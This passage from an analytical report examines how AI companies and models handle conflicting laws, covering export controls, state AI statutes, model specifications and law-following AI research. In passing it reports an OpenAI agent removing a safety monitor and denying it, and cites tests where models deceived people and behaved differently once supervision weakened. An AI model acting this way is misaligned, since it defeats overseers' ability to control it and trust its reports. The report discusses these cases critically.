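The majority in the sulindac case thought that a company should not have to leave the market to comply with the law. In China, leaving might not even comply with Chinese law, because a company that closed its Shanghai subsidiary in response to the BIS guidance would arguably be implementing that guidance on a larger scale.

In November 2026, three US government departments warned American companies about the new Chinese decrees. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports their view that China could use Decree 834 to punish companies for audits or for moving away from a single Chinese supplier. China Money Network reports that another decree lets border officials refuse entry to people covered by Chinese counter-sanctions, including employees of American companies. China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day, according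 to *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026). The American agencies have an interest in making Chinese law sound severe, and they described what China could do. None of these accounts identifies a company that China has punished for closing a cloud business.

Leaving would also not cancel claims that had already arisen. The customer in the Nanjing case could not rely on its foreign arbitration clause once a Chinese court was holding a ship. A cloud company may still have servers, unpaid invoices and former employees in China after it leaves. It would be safer to let each Ascend contract expire and record commercial reasons for not renewing it, though the company would probably be breaching General Prohibition 10 until the last contract expired.

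### Chinese customers of data centres elsewhere

A newer American rule could cause the same conflict outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes controls that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports powerful chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that rents significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of a performance measure that BIS uses, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

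Suppose the same cloud company rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese game studio under a contract that runs until June 2027. To stay below the threshold without a licence, the company would have to take back about 240 of them in February. The studio could then sue the Shanghai subsidiary, as Haiyue sued the banks' subsidiaries, and argue that the company had implemented an American measure against a Chinese customer. If the contract ended in January, the company could offer the studio a smaller contract and would owe it nothing more, but it would still need a commercial reason for the cut.

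China has so far responded to the rule with a conditional threat. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". The foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Decree 835 uses similar language, so an order under it is a real possibility. An order forbidding cloud companies to cut off Chinese customers would remove most of the doubt about the Chinese side of the conflict.

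### Export rules and hiring

Export controls also lead to claims of conflict that turn out to be false when the two laws are compared. The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even in an office in California, as an export to that person's country. A company that designs AI chips may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can open certain files. American immigration law forbids most employers to reject certain applicants because of their citizenship or immigration status. Some employers concluded that export rules required them to hire only citizens, or only citizens and permanent residents.

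The two laws draw their lines in almost the same place:

| Applicant | Needs an export licence to see the technology? | Protected from rejection over citizenship status? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Usually |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | Often | No |

No row in the table combines a licence requirement with protection from rejection. The chip company can hire a refugee from Iran and show her the files without a licence, so export law gives it no reason to turn her away. If a visa holder would need a licence, the company can apply for one or choose another candidate without violating the ban on citizenship discrimination. It must still avoid discriminating by national origin, so it should ask about citizenship rather than birthplace or ancestry. The immigration statute also lets an employer discriminate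 by citizenship where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, so even a true citizens-only rule would not make it impossible to obey both laws.

The Justice Department explained most of this in guidance for employers in April 2023. It advised them to keep questions about export licences separate from the check that every new employee may legally work in the United States. The department said General Motors had combined the two and demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The company agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty.

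That August the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refused to consider them. SpaceX had said that export law prevented it from hiring them. The company sued in response, arguing that the administrative judges who hear such cases held office unconstitutionally, and a federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings in November 2023. The department dropped its case in February 2025, after a change of administration, and gave up the right to bring it again.

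No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, and the withdrawal did not make the company's reading of export law correct. Under the regulations, refugees and people with asylum still need no licence. The visa holder is the only applicant in the table who presents a real difficulty for an employer, because BIS may take weeks or months to decide on a licence and a project may not be able to wait.

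## Many state and provincial AI laws at once: added cost or contradiction

A company that sells AI across the United States may have dozens of laws to compare, and the usual complaint is about their number. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Jay Obernolte's office in June 2026, Erin Houchin, a Republican member of Congress, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", which she said would make it harder for American companies to innovate and compete. That is a claim about cost, and showing that nobody can obey all the laws at once would take different evidence.

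### California and New York side by side

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are meant to prevent catastrophes involving "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. In the table, "additive" means that one state has an extra requirement, and "costly" means that one action can satisfy both states but takes more effort.

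| Matter | California | New York | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Identical |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Identical |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Nearly identical |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Costly |
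| Registration | No equivalent | File a statement with the new office and help pay for it | Additive |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who report catastrophic risks | No equivalent in the Act | Additive |

These laws are compatible. A developer that investigates an incident quickly can send both reports within 72 hours. Illinois now also requires yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, the first state law to do so according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). This adds a duty without creating a contradiction, since neither of the other two states forbids an audit. A contradiction would arise if, for example, New York required developers to publish every incident at once and California required them to keep it secret until they had fixed the flaw.

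These laws are an easy case, however, because New York rewrote its Act to follow California's more closely. State laws on hiring, health care or children's chatbots had no common template and may differ more.

### A count from Canada

Canada also divides power between federal and provincial governments, and a valid federal law prevails over a provincial law that conflicts with it. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, collected AI rules and policies from the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia and broke them into 127 requirements. For each one, Etemad recorded the duty, who owes it, what triggers it, the deadline and the means of enforcement, then compared the five jurisdictions.

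Etemad found 23 requirements that overlap, such as telling people that AI is involved in a decision, and only two potential conflicts. Neither makes it impossible to comply with both sets of rules. Federal rules suggest that outside experts should review high-impact systems, while Ontario emphasises internal oversight, so an organisation can arrange both. Quebec regulates every automated decision that uses personal information, while the federal rules require little for low-impact systems, so an organisation can satisfy both by meeting Quebec's requirements.

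The low number offers limited reassurance. Etemad says the federal directive binds federal institutions, Ontario's law binds provincial public bodies and Quebec's binds private companies. Many of these duties could not conflict because no single organisation owes them all. British Columbia has only policies, and the AI provisions of Ontario's law still await regulations. Etemad accepts that provincial regulation is at an early stage and that this partly explains the low number.

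Etemad also gives a total of 47 federal requirements, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 57. Etemad wrote the study at Scitus Solutions, the firm that developed the compliance framework the study recommends. Even so, a sceptic could refute the main finding by naming one pair of provisions that an organisation cannot obey together.

Etemad separately lists four kinds of conflict that an organisation may face even under a single government:

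- Openness against security. Publishing how a visa system sorts applications could help people cheat it.
- Bias testing against privacy, the problem that the EU's exception for sensitive data addresses.
- Rival definitions of fairness, which a system cannot always satisfy together.
- Accuracy against fairness. In Etemad's invented visa example, removing an 8.3% disparity between groups lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 91.7%.

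The first, second and fourth are usually trade-offs that an organisation can manage. The rival definitions of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together, but only when three of them apply.

### Following the strictest law

Following the strictest law everywhere works for duties that can be ranked on a single scale, such as reporting deadlines. But the law that is strictest on one matter may not cover another. For example, a developer that followed only New York's Act could neglect California's whistleblower rules. Etemad also warns against this approach, because Quebec requires notice of automated decisions even for low-impact systems, which stricter rules elsewhere may not cover.

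It is safer to follow the strictest version of each duty. Etemad goes further and recommends "prudent compliance", which means satisfying every requirement that might apply without first working out which ones do. Etemad says this costs less than the legal analysis but gives no figures. A small firm with one product might well find a lawyer's opinion cheaper than an audit it didn't need. The approach also doesn't help when obeying one rule means breaking another, as with the 7% and 8% avocado rules.

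### Three laws that are compatible only in pairs

Checking laws two at a time is enough to find any contradiction if each law sets a minimum, a maximum or both on the same scale. For example, if fifty states regulate how many days a company keeps its logs, the strictest limits are the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. At most two laws set those limits, and if they are compatible, any number of days between the limits satisfies all fifty.

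Checking pairs can fail when the options differ in kind. Suppose three invented laws each require a chatbot company to check users' ages, and each bans one method:

| Method | Law 1: no copies of identity documents | Law 2: no face scans | Law 3: no sharing data with outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an identity document | Breaks it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Estimate age from a face scan | Satisfies it | Breaks it | Satisfies it |
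| Pay an outside firm to check | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Breaks it |

The company has one lawful method under any two of these laws, but none under all three. If each law covers only users in its own state, the company can use different methods in different states. But it would still have no lawful method for a student who lives in one state and studies in another, if the third state's law covers every customer of companies based there.

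A company can check each method against every law, which takes 150 checks for three methods and fifty laws. It does not have to examine all 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three among those laws.

A new way of checking ages might satisfy all three laws, but no new method could satisfy all the fairness definitions at once. For example, a bank might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, with 60 in the first and 30 in the second who would repay. One state requires equal approval rates for both groups. Another requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who would default. A third requires the bank to choose borrowers so that both groups repay at the same rate.

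| Lending policy | Approval rates | Good payers and defaulters | Repayment rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery that approves half of each group | Equal (50%) | Equal (half of each) | Unequal (60% and 30%) |
| Approve 15 good payers and 5 defaulters from each group | Equal (20%) | Unequal (25% and 50% of good payers) | Equal (75%) |
| Approve every good payer and no defaulters | Unequal (60% and 30%) | Equal (all and none) | Equal (100%) |

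Each policy satisfies two of the laws. To satisfy the first two, the bank has to approve defaulters as readily as good payers. Borrowers in each group then repay at that group's rate, 60% or 30%, which breaks the third law. So the bank can't satisfy all three laws unless it stops lending. According to Etemad, regulations give no guidance on which definition to use, so for now an organisation can choose one.

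### Fifty cheap rules

A company can struggle to comply with many laws even if none of them contradict each other. Using data from 15 Canadian organisations, Etemad estimates that complying with each jurisdiction separately takes 12 to 16 weeks per AI system. Organisations without their own experts also pay $45,000 to $75,000 for outside ones. The time estimate is rough because it simply multiplies three or four weeks by four jurisdictions. This assumes that nobody reuses work, although 60% to 70% of the documents' content overlapped.

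Costs like these fall hardest on small firms. For a company with $1 million in annual revenue, $60,000 is 6% of revenue, while for one with $1 billion it is 0.006%. The California and New York laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for very large developers. The problem is more serious with laws on hiring, lending or privacy, which may cover a ten-person company.

The number of laws also adds to the cost. Suppose each of fifty states requires its own notice, which costs $2,000 to prepare. No legislature would think that a heavy burden, but a company selling in all fifty would pay $100,000. The extra $98,000 is tension, and it would disappear if the states accepted one another's notices.

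The best-known American estimate of such costs concerns privacy laws rather than AI laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The estimate does not show whether any of the laws contradict each other, and a full assessment would also have to count the benefits of privacy protection.

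### Burdens on interstate commerce

High costs can also support a constitutional challenge. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, differs from preemption because it does not require a conflict with a federal statute. Executive Order 14365 relied on it in directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

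A court can still strike down a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike, but only if the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set that test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows how hard it is to win such a case by pointing to costs. California, which gets nearly all its pork from other states, had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The producers said the law would raise production costs by about 9%, and that because meat from many farms mixes on its way to market, even farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to rebuild their barns.

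The producers lost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects on business elsewhere, but they disagreed about how to treat cost. Justice Gorsuch and three others thought the producers had shown only higher costs for some firms, not harm to interstate trade as a whole. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and four of them would have let the case continue. Justice Barrett, the fifth, voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh money against a moral interest in animal welfare.

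Cost can therefore still matter, but an AI company would have to show more than that compliance is expensive. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this will be hard because companies can now apply each state's rules by location. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on adult material online, largely because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. The essay argues that the Supreme Court recognised how much had changed since then when, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

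*Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports the essay only indirectly. The point about location is persuasive for notices, age checks and chatbot answers. It is weaker for rules about building models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and if one state dictated how to train it, people in every other state would get the model trained that way. But the pork producers made much the same argument about mixed meat and still lost.

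### One federal standard or many state ones

Congress can displace state laws without showing that any of them contradict each other. Supporters of a single federal standard say it would spare companies from paying for the same work many times and stop voters in one large state from setting rules for everyone else. Both arguments are strongest for training and testing frontier models, which companies cannot easily do differently for each state. They are weaker for a hiring notice, which a company can rewrite for each state at modest cost.

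The first argument for letting states pass different AI laws is that Congress has not passed a general one. States can also try ideas that Congress has not, as Illinois did with audits, and a mistake in one state's law does less damage than the same mistake in a federal law. Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, adds that many leading AI companies are still based in California even though the state's frontier AI law has applied since January. This is weak evidence, because the law has applied for less than a year and requires fairly little of the companies.

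There are also less drastic remedies than cancelling state laws. California's law, for example, lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own, so developers would not have to file a second report.

Congress has tried several times to go further. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier models.

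In July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Obernolte's office promises "a uniform national standard" for catastrophic risk in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over such risks. If "new" excludes laws already enacted, the bill would leave the current patchwork of state laws in place.

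Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Trahan is now revising the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies and to let the government pause dangerous models. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with narrower limits on state law. Others want the new Congress to pass a lighter federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill has to survive President Trump's veto.

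The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July and referred to House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim's early count gives Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 29 in the House.

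## What model specifications and research on law-following AI say about conflicting laws

A chatbot has to produce some reply when two laws call for different ones, whatever Congress does about state laws. Its developer decides much of how it will respond in advance, through training and a model specification, a written description of how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, and Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct. OpenAI has detailed rules for conflicting instructions, but they work badly for conflicting laws because they depend on a ranking that governments do not have.

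### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

OpenAI has narrowed its rule about law since the first Model Spec of May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* instructed models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version told the model only not to break the law itself. The change reduces the number of laws that can conflict, because a model that must not facilitate anything illegal has to consider the law of every place where a user might act. If someone in Chicago asks how to brew beer for a cousin in a country that bans alcohol, the first rule raises a problem that the second largely avoids.

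In the October 2025 version of its model specification, OpenAI (2025) told models to operate within "applicable legal constraints", including local law where it deploys a model locally. Which laws apply may depend on where the developer and the user are. If they are in different countries, the laws of both may apply, and the passage doesn't explain how to choose between them.

The same document ranks every instruction a model might receive. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank next, followed by the deployer's instructions, the user's requests, and guidelines that context can override. A lower instruction does not apply if it conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher one.

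This is close to American preemption law. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot never to forecast interest rates, and a customer asks for a forecast. No reply can obey both instructions, a conflict that preemption law calls impossibility. If the customer instead asks for a short story in which a banker predicts next year's rates, writing it might comply with the wording of the bank's instruction but would defeat the instruction's purpose, which preemption law calls an obstacle. The bank's instruction prevails in both cases because it ranks higher.

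National laws have no such ranking. They all enter through one system-level passage, headed "Comply with applicable laws". A deployer therefore cannot switch off legal compliance, but no country's law outranks another's. OpenAI's other rules for conflicting instructions do not fill the gap:

| Conflict between instructions | What the model should do | Use for two conflicting laws |
|---|---|---|
| They have different ranks | Follow the higher one | None, because both laws enter at the same rank |
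| They have the same rank | Follow the one in the later message | None, because a later law is not a later message |
| Both are root rules | Do nothing | Works by analogy if both laws are prohibitions |

OpenAI describes its root rules as mostly prohibitive, so doing nothing usually satisfies them. But one root rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and another forbids it to give out private information. Suppose a user reports that a neighbour has taken an overdose and asks for the private phone number of the neighbour's sister. A model that detected a conflict and did nothing would break the rule about harm. It could obey both rules by urging the user to call an ambulance and declining to look up the number. A model could make the same mistake with laws if it stopped when it detected a conflict, without looking for a way to obey both.

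A user cannot create a legal duty by quoting a law. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text, files and web pages have no authority of their own, so a model that finds a statute on a website should treat it as information. If such text had authority, anyone could steer the model with an invented statute. The model still has to judge whether a real statute applies.

### Local law and its limits

When local law makes a model omit something the Spec would otherwise allow, OpenAI requires the model to mark the omission in each response. The model must identify the type of information and the reason for omitting it, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything it adds because of local law. The chatbot that may not write about the 1989 killings in Beijing would therefore have to tell users in China that the law prevents it from doing so.

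If the government forbids that notice, no reply from the chatbot can satisfy both the government and OpenAI. The duties to obey local law and to give notice appear in the same passage at the same rank, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the chatbot should follow. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by staying out of the country, but the chatbot can't make that choice.

OpenAI also requires that legal compliance be consistent with its "red-line principles", which include never helping with persecution or mass surveillance. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, it adds a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. In the invented medicine case, one country's court forbids a chatbot to mention liver damage and another country's regulator requires the warning. ChatGPT should probably give the warning because of OpenAI's commitment to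 safety information, but the court's order would still bind OpenAI. OpenAI encourages other companies to adopt the commitment but does not require it, so a pharmacy's chatbot built on the same model might behave differently.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on faithfulness now contains an updated ranking of instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable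 laws". This makes legal compliance more prominent, but it does not help a model choose between two applicable laws.

Under a new note, the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions. A developer may serve two countries through two separate systems, each following local rules. But an agent that may not do something in one country should not have another agent do it elsewhere, unless someone with authority has set up that division.

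Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too clear-cut to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A case in which nobody could obey both laws would be a more useful example. Even a good example would help only as far as training makes the model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

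### Judgment and refusal at Anthropic and Microsoft

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, is the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. It covers the general-access Claude models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a Claude model built for a particular customer may treat law differently. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference matters when laws conflict, because a ranking of rules either produces an answer or visibly fails to, whereas a model that relies on judgment always produces one, though users may find it hard to predict.

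The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values that Claude should weigh, alongside privacy, access to information and people's welfare. Claude should not help a deployer act illegally against the deployer's own users, for example through unlawful data collection or discrimination. Anthropic does not rank one country's law above another's.

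The constitution also contains a short list of absolute limits, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic notes that Claude can always respect all of these limits at once, because they restrict only what Claude does and it can always refuse. Laws may not offer the same guarantee, because legislators can require actions as well as pass prohibitions. Anthropic also tells Claude that refusing is never automatically safe in other respects.

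Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, 2026). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This instruction is sound for an agent that could complete a sale only by evading an export ban, but it does not resolve the case where another law requires the sale. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

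### Agents with legal duties of their own

Some legal scholars go further and propose designing AI agents to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that governments should impose legal duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that satisfy them. An agent would have legal duties but no rights, and would serve its principal (the person or organisation giving it instructions) only within the law.

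*Law-Following AI* (2025) contrasts law-following AI with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when doing so benefits its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. Faced with two incompatible laws, a henchman would compare the likely penalties and break the law with the lighter one. A law-following agent can't choose this way. Its designers want it to refuse illegal actions, but in a true impossibility refusing is also illegal.

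Putting duties on agents would also affect the result of the joint-compliance test, because an agent can take actions as well as produce text. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind an agent that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and they expect it to find the relevant laws, follow changes in them and consult lawyers in hard cases. If its principal allowed it, such an agent could also draft an export licence application or ask a court to clarify an order. It would therefore face fewer impossibilities than a chatbot, but more than a company that can rebuild its product or leave a market.

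*Law-Following AI* proposes that an agent obey a limited list of laws. It leaves the exact list open but gives priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and fraud. Limiting the list removes many conflicts, since nearly every country forbids fraud and theft. But Germany and the United States treat Holocaust denial differently, so an agent also has to know which country's criminal and constitutional law to follow.

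The proposal also lets an agent take some legal risk, meaning that it may sometimes do something it thinks could be illegal. This helps when the agent is unsure whether laws conflict. Suppose an agent's principal asks it to clear out a folder, and the agent estimates a 95% chance that a privacy law requires deletion and a 2% chance that a court order requires the company to keep the files. An agent that could take no legal risk could neither delete the folder nor keep it. One that could take a small risk could delete it, though it would be wiser to spend a few minutes asking someone about the court order first, because deletion is hard to undo.

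### Whether law is easier to follow than morality

In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to examine the proposal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) restates the case for using law, rather than moral principles chosen by a developer, to limit what an agent will do for its principal. It argues that democratically enacted laws are more legitimate. Laws also come from a small set of recognised sources, such as statutes and court decisions, and are usually more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean.

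Most of these advantages shrink when an agent works across borders. Germany's speech law gets its legitimacy from German voters, but people in Chicago had no vote on it, and nobody elected the Chinese officials who regulate chatbots. Each country also adds its own recognised sources of law. Courts can settle a dispute within one legal system but not one between two systems, as OpenAI found with its deleted chats. The rules are still precise, but when two of them conflict, that precision may only make it clearer that nobody can obey both.

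The workshop's participants largely agreed that the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents work for governments. Lawsuits already restrain officials less than they restrain private companies, because of legal immunity, public funds that pay the damages and the prospect of pardons. An AI agent working for a government would not fear prison or disgrace either, so building in respect for law matters more. Conflicting laws also cause the least difficulty in government work, since an agent in an American federal agency works mostly under one legal system with a clear ranking of laws. An agent that buys goods in six countries for a private company needs far more help with jurisdiction, and the case for requiring it to follow the law is less settled.

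Some participants thought that ordinary liability would give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted it, because insurers would pay many of the claims and similar insurance has apparently done little to improve cybersecurity. Liability has a further weakness when laws conflict, because a company that will be liable whichever law its agent breaks has a reason to prefer the cheaper breach, as a henchman would.

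Katalina Hernandez Delgado criticised the proposal's engineering in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). She accepts that the law could impose duties on agents, since it already recognises entities that have some duties without being full legal persons, but she doubts that developers can keep agents obedient. In published tests, capable models have deceived people and ignored explicit prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law under evaluation and stop when supervision weakens. Conflicting laws would make this disobedience harder to detect, because the agent could excuse almost any breach by citing a second law that seemed to require it.

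### Finding the law that applies

An agent has to know which laws govern an act before it can compare them. Kolt and colleagues, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat this as part of a wider field they call legal alignment. The field includes designing AI systems to comply with law, using lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how models apply written principles, and using legal ideas such as agency as patterns for building trustworthy systems. They suggest that a system could work out the governing law from locations, facts about the user and contracts. This would identify the laws that might apply, but when there are two, the system needs a further rule for choosing between them.

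Lawyers have rules for deciding which country's law governs many private disputes. Two companies can agree in a contract that English law governs it, and an AI agent can read the clause. But a contract cannot override an export ban or a privacy regulator's powers, and most of the disputes that trouble AI companies involve public law of that kind. Governments could agree on a common rule by treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, explores agents that follow treaties.

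A chatbot also has poor evidence about a user's location. The user may write in German and mention Leipzig while the account's billing address is in Ohio. The October 2026 Model Spec adds guidance on using past conversations and memories as context, and Mowshowitz reports that it warns the model not to overgeneralise from them. That caution applies to legal inferences too, since someone who asked about Leipzig last month may be at home in Ohio today. The developer's records are usually a better guide than the conversation.

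### Experiments on conflicting principles

The best evidence about conflict within specifications comes from a test of moral and practical values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025) paired values from a list of more than 3,000 that AI models express. They generated over 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully serve both values in a pair. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each reply favoured either value.

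The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. On requests where these models disagreed most, all five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as they did elsewhere. Some of these requests exposed contradictory principles, and others exposed gaps in the text. Three AI judges agreed only moderately about whether replies complied, which suggests the text was unclear, though the judges may also have made mistakes.

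The test used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Its method of looking for disagreement should still be useful, because a developer can use it to find weak passages without knowing the right answer in advance. But a value conflict differs from a legal one. A model can give up a little helpfulness and a little caution, while a company cannot partly comply with a requirement to delete a transcript by day 30.

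Unclear wording can also create apparent conflicts that a closer reading resolves. For example, two models that disagree about whether a retention law covers deleted drafts will also disagree about whether it conflicts with a deletion law. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. The models judged more consistently when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them, much as legislators amend statutes and courts follow settled methods of reading them.

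No published experiment appears to test whether models can identify the governing jurisdiction, or whether they report conflicts that do not exist. A test would need pairs of laws already known to conflict or to be compatible. Researchers could use the California and Florida avocado standards to test whether a model invents a conflict, and Brennan's 7% and 8% rules to test whether it misses a real one. They would have to count the two errors separately, because a model that called every pair of laws incompatible would never miss a real conflict. Models may well tend to invent conflicts, because their training data contain many complaints from companies about incompatible laws and far fewer careful comparisons.

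### Unjust laws

A model may also face a law that it can obey but arguably should not. The joint-compliance test does not resolve this conflict between law and morality. Developers and scholars disagree about how much a model should defer to the law.

The simplest policy is to obey every valid law that applies. This keeps a private company from deciding which laws deserve to be obeyed, and citizens who dislike a law can try to change it through elections and courts. But a valid law can be monstrous. South Africa's apartheid statutes, for example, were valid under the country's constitution. Even the case for law-following AI in Lawfare's proceedings includes the concession that law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour.

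Giving priority to central laws, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, avoids some bad results because an agent could give less weight to a minor but oppressive regulation. But it does not reliably separate just laws from unjust ones, because oppressive governments often write persecution into their criminal codes. Someone also has to choose which laws count as central, and if the developer chooses, the policy moves towards obeying the developer's reading of the law.

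OpenAI already does some of this through its red lines, since it tells models to obey local law only in ways consistent with them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) opposes AI whose "benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". A developer that judges the laws of every country where it sells holds a good deal of that control. The red lines limit the danger because they are short and public, so outsiders can criticise them, and because few people would defend a law requiring help with genocide or torture. A developer that overrode ordinary tax or advertising laws because it thought them unwise would be much harder to defend.

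Anthropic relies more on conscience. Its January 2026 constitution says that professional standards and basic decency restrain people when the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse, and that Anthropic wants Claude to provide a similar restraint. This could stop an agent from helping officials carry out a lawful but atrocious order. But allowing an agent to refuse on grounds of conscience is different from allowing it to break laws it dislikes, which would be dangerous in a system that makes mistakes and talks to millions of people.

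When a law commands something unjust, a model can often avoid taking part by refusing. A model asked to compile a list of dissidents can decline, and any penalty falls on the company, which can fight the order or leave the country. Refusal does not help when a law unjustly forbids something. A chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings is doing what the censor wants. To resist, it would have to give the forbidden answer, which would expose the company's local staff, and perhaps the user, to punishment.

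That decision belongs with the company, which can consult lawyers, warn its staff and withdraw the product. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now wants its models to support human oversight and to flag decisions they disagree with. A model that considers a censorship rule unjust can tell its developer so and, where the law allows, tell users that it is withholding an answer. If it secretly ignored the rule, the developer could not correct it when its moral judgment was wrong.

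## A procedure for developers and specification writers

When a model flags a conflict between laws, someone has to work out whether the conflict is real. The nine steps in this table are a proposed way to do this, with the steps and their order drawn from the judges' questions in the cases about drug labels, deleted chats and Chinese chips. No court or regulator prescribes them. A company can stop as soon as it finds an action that satisfies both laws.

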